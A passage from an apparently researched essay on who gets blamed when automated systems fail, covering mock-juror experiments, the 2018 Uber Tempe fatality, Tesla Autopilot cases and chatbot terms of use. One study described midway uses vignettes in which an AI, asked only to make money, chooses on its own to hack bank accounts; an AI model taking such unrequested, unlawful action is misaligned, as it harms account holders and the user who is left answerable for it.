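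A jury is more like the representative sample of Americans than a panel of online workers, so the 17-point figure is a poor guide to what jurors would do. The representative sample blamed both parties heavily, with average scores of roughly 66 to 70. Studies 4 and 5 also left out the fully automated car, so they can't show whether the human's presence lowered the machine's score among the general public.

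A human's presence seems to reduce blame on the machine much less when the human has done nothing wrong. In a second set of vignettes, the main driver stayed on course and the backup driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants in the first two studies gave the driver who made the mistake about 60 points more blame than the other driver, whether the one at fault was a person or a machine. If the housing clerk had refused to confirm the rejection and the software had sent it anyway, people would probably not blame her.

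### "Fumble bias" after a handoff

Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, tested whom people blame when a machine hands over control before an accident. Thirty jury-eligible Americans each read descriptions of 16 crashes of a semi-autonomous car in which the AI had told the driver to take over. The crashes differed in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how soon after the handoff the crash came. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), with 50 for equal fault.

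The average was 12.5, and no single crash averaged as much as 28. Avery then replaced the AI on the scale with its developers for one new group of 30 people, and with the company that created it for another. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, so participants still placed most of the fault on the driver. Avery calls this "fumble bias", the tendency to fault the person who receives a handoff even if it left them little chance of success.

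Another 35 people answered questions about blame, legal liability and *proximate cause*, the legal term for a cause closely enough connected to the harm to make someone liable. Their answers hardly differed across the three. Avery's participants may not have distinguished between these questions, which courts treat as separate.

Thirty people is a small sample, but the result was so lopsided that chance is unlikely to explain it. The 95% confidence interval for the first average ran from 7 to 18. The design is a bigger problem. In some vignettes the driver had been holding the wheel for thirty minutes or more when the car crashed, and it seems fair to blame that driver. Participants assigned blame on a single scale, where any blame they took from the AI went to the human, so the scale could not measure how much blame they felt in total. Every car also had a human driver, so the experiment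 cannot show that the driver's presence reduced the blame on the company.

Avery next ran an experiment with a better comparison, asking 130 people about a court in which an expert adviser recommended bail amounts. Judges had to review every case and could not treat the recommendation as decisive, a rule Avery modelled on *Loomis*, but they hardly ever departed from the advice. In one case, the adviser recommended bail of $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man accused of assault and battery, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The judge agreed, and the man spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Auditors later concluded that racial bias might have influenced the decision.

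Half the participants read that the adviser was an AI, and half that it was a human expert. On a scale from 0 (entirely the judge's fault) to 100 (entirely the adviser's), ratings averaged 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human, which was not significantly different from an even split. The judge did the same thing in both versions, so the nine-point difference is good evidence that people fault a human more for following a machine's advice than for following a person's. The difference is far smaller than the imbalance in the car crashes, where participants may have blamed the driver partly because the driver was at the wheel.

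Avery also tried to correct the bias. Of 80 new participants, half first read a passage about research showing that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. They averaged 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. But the passage said that handoffs set people up to fail, which came close to telling participants what to answer. In a trial, the company's lawyers could call an expert who disagreed. Opinions also varied more among those who had read the passage, and Avery suggests that some of them blamed the judge more after learning how badly people perform after a handoff.

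### Loan officers and drone overseers

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, made a similar comparison in four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read that a two-member lending team at a bank had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they could repay. One member was always human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. Nothing in the text indicated which member had caused the mistake. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two, and gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. Most of the differences were close to 10 points.

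This happened even when participants imagined that they were the employee and had a reason to blame the machine. In the first experiment, they assigned themselves 47.8 out of 100 points of responsibility when paired with an AI and 40.8 when paired with a colleague. The AI still received slightly more than half of the responsibility in that experiment, but in the other three, the human paired with an AI received more than half.

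Participants could use the sliders to blame only the two teammates, not the bank that chose the system or the developer that built it, so the experiments don't show whether either company would escape blame. Nyilasy and colleagues also didn't publish their study plans before collecting data (preregistration), and every scenario concerned lending.

How responsible overseers feel depends on having a choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from an autonomous delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, the screen listed six actions. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six or from only four, two or one, with the rest greyed out. In the last emergency, every available action led to a crash.

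Participants with only one action to select felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, but ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. Participants in all the groups could also reject every action, but they rarely did.

Two selectable actions were enough to restore the feeling of responsibility, and ratings did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions. A designer could therefore easily keep overseers feeling responsible without giving them much control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". The housing clerk can either confirm a rejection or refuse to, so she may feel responsible for the man's eviction even though she had only 72 seconds to read his file.

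Observers may blame human supervisors more than the supervisors blame themselves. In Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth experiment, people paired with an AI assigned themselves 56 points of blame, but assigned 64 to a fictional employee called Jo in the same position.

### Moral capacity or freedom to choose

Avery attributes fumble bias to *moral capacity*, the ability to make moral judgments. The idea comes from research on how people identify causes. Avery describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and later none are left. Participants tended to say that the professor had caused the shortage and the assistant had not. If breaking a rule makes someone look more like the cause, and people don't think a machine can do anything morally wrong,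 the human will look more like the cause of a shared failure.

Developers and the people who make up companies can do wrong, but Avery thinks they are too far removed from the accident and too dispersed for people to fault them directly. People would first have to fault the AI and then trace that fault back to its makers.

Participants in the bail study rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18. They also tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher. This is weak evidence that they faulted the AI less because they thought it had less moral capacity. The AI was low on both measures, so the same correlation would appear if people excused it for another reason.

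Nyilasy and colleagues also tested whether participants' views of the AI's mind explained the shift in responsibility. Participants rated the AI lower than a human colleague on telling right from wrong, understanding feelings, remembering things and making plans, but these ratings did not account for the shift. Ratings of autonomy, or how free each teammate was to act independently, accounted for a little under half of it. Participants may therefore have excused the AI because they thought it had less freedom to act differently. The researchers measured these beliefs without changing them, so they can't rule out other causes.

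Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much the AI decided. About 160 people read one of several stories in which an AI system hacked into bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI had chosen to hack, the ratings were 49.7 for the user and 73.7 for the AI.

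This fits the autonomy explanation, although the user in the second story had also done nothing wrong. Autonomy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles of user and AI, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI had been for the same action.

### Experiments in which people blamed the machine as much or more

*Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on the subject, with 2,647 participants. They acted as investigators of a collision at a busy junction, in which either a taxi driver or a self-driving car had hit another car and injured the person in it. At first, they blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver (64.0 against 59.8 out of 100). After they learned more, including whether the driver or car could have foreseen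 the crash and had tried to prevent it, they no longer blamed one significantly more than the other.

Participants also blamed the taxi company far more when the car drove itself (68.4) than when a person was driving (34.8). Part of this difference is reasonable, because a company that sends out a car without a driver has more control over how the car drives. But the result also shows that people readily blame a company when there is no driver to focus on. The injured person also received slightly more blame in the self-driving case (26.3 against 20.9).

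In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) gave 628 people vignettes about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently. Across three studies, participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other, again regardless of which was human.

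Earlier findings were also mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the systems more than the humans, a healthcare study in which they blamed both similarly, and an agriculture study in which they blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision.

### What may reconcile the results

The experiments differ in the human's role, in who made a mistake and in whom participants were able to blame.

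| Experiment | Human's role | Who made a mistake | Whom participants could blame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and Levine, Studies 1 and 2 | Main or backup driver | Both | Human and machine (or its company), rated separately | Machine blamed less when it shared the car with a human |
| Avery, car crashes | Took over from the AI | Often unclear | Human or AI (or its makers), on one scale | Most fault on the human |
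| Avery, bail | Judge who followed advice | Both | Judge or adviser, on one scale | Judge faulted more if the adviser was an AI |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Member of a lending team | Unknown | Two teammates, on one scale | Human more responsible if the teammate was an AI |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Sole driver, or none | Varied | Driver or car, company and victim, rated separately | Car blamed slightly more at first, then equally |
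| Meier and colleagues | Acted independently | Varied | Human and machine | No difference between human and machine |
| Carro and Lagnado | Gave instructions | AI alone, or both | User and AI, rated separately | Depended on who chose to hack |

Much of the disagreement disappears if people mainly blame whoever has done something wrong. A supervisor's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, so each one she misses is also a mistake of her own. An organisation that appoints a supervisor therefore gives people someone else to blame whenever the system fails. If blame for one party reduces blame for the other, as Meier and colleagues found, people will blame the machine less even if they have no bias against humans. The bail and lending experiments suggest some bias as well, because people assigned more of the fault to the human when the other party was a machine.

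Blame also depends on whether participants can blame the company. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as an important cause and reduced the user's causal role, but not the AI's. Experiments that leave the company out may therefore exaggerate how much people blame the user. But adding the company does not always help the human. In Avery's study, drivers received most of the fault even when the company was the only alternative.

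People who had the last chance to prevent the harm did not consistently receive more blame. In Awad and Levine's studies, the backup driver had that chance. The backup received 6.8 points less blame than the main driver in Study 2 and 1.7 points more in Study 3, and the difference was not significant in Studies 4 and 5. In Avery's bail study, the judge made the final decision in both versions, but participants faulted the judge more than the adviser only when the adviser was an AI.

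Finally, people may blame one party and expect another to pay, as when someone blames the driver for a crash but wants the manufacturer to compensate the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Lima and colleagues in which participants held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. In court, however, the jury's division of fault can decide who pays.

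### When a few points of fault decide who pays

Nguyen and colleagues studied this step with 199 mock jurors in the United States, each of whom judged two of four cases involving generative AI. In one case, criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In the others, an AI system produced a harmful weight-loss plan, leaked a manuscript or deleted business files. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case.

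The researchers then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and so cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user, the victim or both, which Nguyen and colleagues call "blame leakage". If participants had thought that a company should answer for its AI, they would have added the whole share to the company's.

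Some of this leakage may just be arithmetic. If a participant removes the AI and scales up the other three shares in proportion, the user's and victim's percentages rise even though their shares relative to the company's stay the same. Leakage beyond what proportional scaling would produce occurred in 27% of the judgments. One participant, for example, gave the victim 10%, the user 35%, the AI 15% and the company 40%. After removing the AI, the participant gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the company only 30%, although there was one party fewer to blame.

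A small shift in fault can have a large effect on compensation because some American rules contain what Nguyen and colleagues call *liability cliffs*, percentages of fault at which a victim's compensation drops to nothing or a defendant can become liable for all of it. Under *contributory negligence*, a victim who is even 1% at fault receives nothing. Under a common compromise, the victim receives nothing once their fault reaches 50%. *Joint and several liability* creates a cliff for defendants by letting a victim collect the full compensation from any defendant who is even slightly at fault. In one variant, this applies only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. Rules without a cliff reduce each payment in proportion to fault.

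Suppose a man loses $100,000 because of an AI system, and a juror first assigns 45% of the fault to him, 40% to the company and 15% to the AI. If the AI's share goes to the company, he remains at 45% and receives $55,000. If the juror scales up the other two shares in proportion, he rises to about 53%. He would then receive about $47,000 under a rule without a cliff, and nothing under a rule that bars compensation at 50%. (These figures are invented, but the rules are the ones in the study.)

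In the last phase, participants learned which rules applied and saw a live calculation of who would pay what. Few adjusted their percentages to avoid a cliff, although sympathy for a victim might have led them to. After participants learned of a cliff, 10 of 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only about rules without cliffs. After statistical adjustment, knowing about a cliff made an outcome favourable to the victim about 4 percentage points more likely. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated their earlier reasons almost word for word. None of those who crossed a threshold and explained why mentioned the money.

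### How far vignettes predict real juries

Participants in these experiments knew that the cases were invented and that their answers would affect nobody. Awad and Levine point out that research comparing hypothetical and real moral decisions has found differences mostly in how people themselves would act, and less in how they judge others. This gives some reason to take the vignettes seriously, since jurors judge others. But jurors also spend days on evidence that a vignette compresses into a paragraph. In Stojilović and colleagues' experiment, five further facts were enough to remove the initial difference between car and driver.

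Jurors also deliberate as a group, whereas participants in all these experiments answered alone. Avery notes that research on deliberation is inconsistent, but that discussion can push a group towards a more extreme version of what its members already thought. In that case, a jury might blame the operator more than its members would individually. But one juror who has worked with a similar system might persuade the rest that the operator had no realistic chance of preventing the failure.

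Evidence from actual trials suggests that mock jurors may behave differently from real ones. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue of states where victims receive nothing if they are more than 50% at fault. Juries in those states were less likely than juries in states without that cutoff to put a victim above 50%. Real jurors may therefore adjust their findings to protect a victim more often than the mock jurors did, though the difference may also arise because different kinds of case reach trial in those states. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals, which could hurt a company that blames its operator. The same jurors were more suspicious of injured individuals, which could help a company that blames the victim.

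Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient on manufacturers when both driver and car have erred, and argue that national safety regulation may therefore be needed. The 2.6-point gap in their representative sample is weak support for this prediction, because a competent lawyer could probably move a jury by more. Jurors' expected reactions can still matter in cases that never reach trial because, as Avery points out, lawyers and insurers base settlement offers partly on whom they think a jury would blame. If they expect a jury to blame the operator, a company can settle for less, whether or not a jury would actually have done so.

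## Drivers held responsible for automated cars

Crashes of automated cars provide better evidence than experiments of who is convicted or has to pay damages, because the cars record what their sensors detected and what the driver did, and investigators and courts can examine the data. Experiments can only show whom people are inclined to blame. An Arizona court convicted a safety driver whom Uber had employed to watch a test car. A Florida jury found a Tesla driver mainly responsible for a death, but also ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

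### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table is based on *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

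| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
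| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers a bicycle directly in the car's path, identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
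| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and prepares to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but failed to predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although it used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers for that situation.

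Uber's braking software made things worse. To avoid violent braking at false alarms, the system waited one second whenever it calculated that avoiding a collision would require hard braking. If the danger remained, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, not just to reduce the impact. It also did not alert the driver during that second, so Vasquez's first warning came a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg.

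The car had Volvo's own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said that the radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done less well.

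### The driver's share and the company's

Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

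Vasquez's lawyers disputed what she had been looking at, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. They said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed she was not. Whichever account is right, she was not watching the road. She fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone less well than the pilots of flight 447, who were struggling with confusing alarms, because her car would have responded to her and her employer had told her not to use a phone.

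The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its safety drivers and a lack of measures to keep them alert. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The unit that tested the cars had no safety division or formal safety plan. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events. It then gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people.

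Uber also had reason to know that its rule against phones was not enough. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the rule. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but managers rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails.

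Vasquez's inattention was a serious lapse even if it was predictable, and the NTSB had good grounds for listing it first among the causes. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. But Uber had removed two other safeguards that might have saved Herzberg, and was relying on Vasquez alone. Volvo's automatic emergency braking would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe, and a second person in the car might have noticed Herzberg or kept Vasquez off her phone.

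### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber bore no criminal liability for the crash, but accounts that say it bore no liability at all leave out its settlement with Herzberg's family. Vanian (2018) reported the settlement eleven days after the crash, in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*. It covered her husband and daughter, according to Cyprus Mail's *Uber reaches settlement with family of autonomous vehicle victim*, and the parties did not disclose its terms. The settlement does not show that Uber was at fault, but it does mean that Uber thought the family's claim was worth resolving. It also meant that no civil jury weighed Uber's conduct against Vasquez's.

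In March 2019 the prosecutor in charge of the case wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The letter gave no reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The prosecutor came from a neighbouring county, because the county where Herzberg died had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign.

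Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the court could reduce her felony to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

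At the sentencing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. That had been true of safety drivers when Uber put two people in each car. Once Uber cut this to one, Vasquez also had to note unusual events on the tablet, although she was not doing so when the car hit Herzberg. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee, and he asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The judge's sentence was much longer but kept her out of prison.

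*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB's estimate suggests that Vasquez would not have needed to respond instantly if she had already been watching the road. But a driver who relied on the car to warn her would have had no chance of saving Herzberg. It was therefore reasonable to prosecute Vasquez for how she did her job, but the prosecution left nobody criminally responsible for how Uber had designed that job.

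### Autopilot and the instruction to stay attentive

Uber paid Vasquez to supervise its car, whereas Tesla's customers supervise cars they have bought. Tesla's Autopilot feature combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class Autopilot as Level 2 automation, which means it can steer, accelerate and brake but needs a person to watch it constantly. Tesla also sells a more capable system called Full Self-Driving, and added "(Supervised)" to its name in 2024. Tesla tells drivers they must stay attentive and be ready to take over.

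Names like "Full Self-Driving" encourage drivers to trust the car, while the instructions make them responsible for what it does. A driver who takes the name literally and relaxes is breaking the instructions, which Tesla can cite after a crash. Adding "Supervised" makes the name more accurate, because someone has to watch the car, but it doesn't make watching any easier. Critics could therefore call the names AI washing and the instructions humanwashing.

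The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, criticised the older name, "Autopilot", in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It wrote that the name "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control", whereas other manufacturers generally used words such as "assist" or "team". It also criticised Autosteer for resisting and then switching off when a driver tried to adjust the car's course by hand. Rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

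NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were too poor. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes for which NHTSA could measure this. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

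These drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's criteria for staying engaged, which relied on detecting their hands on the wheel. Tesla told drivers to pay attention, but a driver could rest a hand on the wheel, think about something else and receive no warning.

The figures show what tended to go wrong when Autopilot failed. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. The figures do not show that Autopilot made crashes more common than in ordinary driving, because NHTSA was looking for patterns in reported crashes, and gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate uncertain.

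In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot, about two million, to improve the warnings. The company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another to assess whether the recall had worked.

### Disengagement before impact

Some critics have accused Tesla of switching Autopilot off just before a crash so that the company can say the driver was in control. The accusation draws on NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), which examined 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with available video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

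This confirms that Autopilot disengaged late, but not why. NHTSA did not attribute a motive to Tesla, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of these crashes, so the car sometimes braked to reduce the impact after Autopilot disengaged. Late disengagement also did little to hide the crashes, because NHTSA counted all 16 as Autopilot crashes and Tesla says its safety statistics include any crash in which Autopilot was active within five seconds of impact.

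A late handoff can still mislead people. A company could truthfully say that Autopilot was off at the moment of impact, and someone who heard only that would probably assume the driver had been driving. As with flight 447, the driver receives control with little time left to use it. Logs from eleven of the crashes show that all the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Four of them had received no alert about their attention during that use of Autopilot.

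NHTSA found 111 crashes in which drivers appeared to have switched off Autosteer by accident, by turning the wheel too hard, while the cruise control kept the car moving. These drivers had become responsible for steering but may have believed that the car was still doing it. Of the 55 crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off. These crashes are stronger evidence against the design than the sixteen late disengagements, because a clearer signal could have given the drivers time to act.

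### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the Chevrolet. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the car's system had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two people.

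Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla, arguing that it had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Both arguments have some merit. McGee's conduct would have been dangerous in any car, but he might have been less willing to look for his phone if he had not expected the car to drive itself.

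In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver, McGee, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct rather than cover a victim's losses, so the jury could find the driver twice as responsible as Tesla and still decide that Tesla deserved punishment.

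The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held McGee primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

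The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court calculated the limit from Tesla's share alone, the punitive award would fall to about $129 million. The states argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. That is a reason to limit the amount, but has little bearing on whether Tesla should pay anything for its part in the crash.

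### Settlements and the name "Autopilot"

Tesla has kept other cases away from juries. In September 2026, just before trial, it settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in California, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026). The terms are confidential. Genesis Mendoza's Model S was travelling at about 70 mph with Autopilot engaged when it hit a fire truck that was blocking the road at an earlier accident. The crash killed Mendoza and seriously injured his brother Caleb.

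In May 2025, before the settlement, Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading and held that the family could sue over Elon Musk's public statements about the system, according to a second Chinese report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). He dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed information but allowed the fraud claim to proceed. Because Tesla settled, no jury decided whether the name had misled Mendoza. In June 2026 Tesla settled another case, over the death of a pedestrian hit by a car using Full Self-Driving, according to the same report.

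California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, reached a similar view in December 2025, when it adopted an administrative judge's decision that Tesla had misled consumers by using "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing. The department gave Tesla time to change the wording so that it could avoid a suspension of its licence to sell cars, and Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state. The decision concerned advertising, so it did not settle who was at fault in any crash.

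Tesla is also fighting class actions by buyers who say it made false promises about self-driving. It has asked a federal appeals court to break up the classes, arguing that nothing proves every member saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. This is a fair point, but it also applies to warnings. If a company can't assume that buyers read its website, it can't assume that they read the owner's manual either. Messages on the car's screen are better evidence that a driver received a warning, but they don't show that the driver understood how hard it would be to follow.

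### When the warning defence works

Tesla's usual defence is that it warned drivers and they chose not to listen. This defence succeeded before a Los Angeles jury in 2023, after Justine Hsu's Model S swerved into a kerb on Autopilot and injured her. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself. Later that year, another Californian jury found for Tesla over a crash that killed the driver, Micah Lee. That verdict is weaker support for the defence, because the two sides disagreed about whether Autopilot was engaged.

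Tesla's defence is strongest when the driver overrode the system. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver in June 2026 after a Model 3 crashed into her home in Katy, Texas. The driver said that Autopilot was on, but the NTSB found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Blaming the driver in such a case is not necessarily an attempt to protect the product.

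The driver in *Benavides* had also overridden part of the system, but Tesla still lost, possibly because the people who sued were bystanders. Hsu had agreed to supervise her car, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo had never received a warning from Tesla or agreed to anything. This difference could matter even if juries divided fault in the same way. If McGee had been injured and had sued Tesla in a state where victims who are at least 50% at fault receive nothing, his 67% share of the fault would have defeated his claim, although Tesla was partly responsible. A warning that shifts some of the fault to the driver can therefore defeat a driver's claim completely but only reduce what a bystander receives.

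These are only a few trials, and Tesla settled with the Mendozas even though the person at the wheel was one of the victims. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlements are poor evidence of how often the defence would succeed.

Warnings give a company less protection from safety regulators. NHTSA wrote in 2022 that misuse by a driver does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. That is a better test than whether the company issued a warning, because it considers what drivers were likely to do after reading the warning. Prosecutors have concentrated on the driver. In 2022 they charged a man with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot in California and killed two people. LAist reports that this was believed to be the first felony case against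 a driver using a partly automated system.

A company that relies on its drivers' attention can also monitor it. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert the driver and notify a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber had introduced neither measure earlier, after catching 18 drivers on their phones.

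## How terms and warnings make users answerable for AI output

Just as Tesla's customers agree to supervise a car, people who use the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude agree by contract to check what the system produces and to bear most of the loss if they miss a mistake. These contracts make the customer the system's formal overseer, but many customers are badly placed to do the job because they asked a question they did not know the answer to.

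### What users agree to check

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users should not rely on anything Claude writes or does without "independently confirming" that it is accurate. The table compares the main clauses for individual users. (OpenAI has separate terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.)

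| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Checking** | User must evaluate output before using or sharing it | User should confirm output and actions independently before relying on them |
| **Warranties** | None, and the user relies on output at their sole risk | None, and the user relies on output and actions at their own risk |
| **Most the company will pay** | The last 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | The last six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
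| **Who covers the company's costs if a third party sues it over the customer's use** | Businesses and organisations | Every user |

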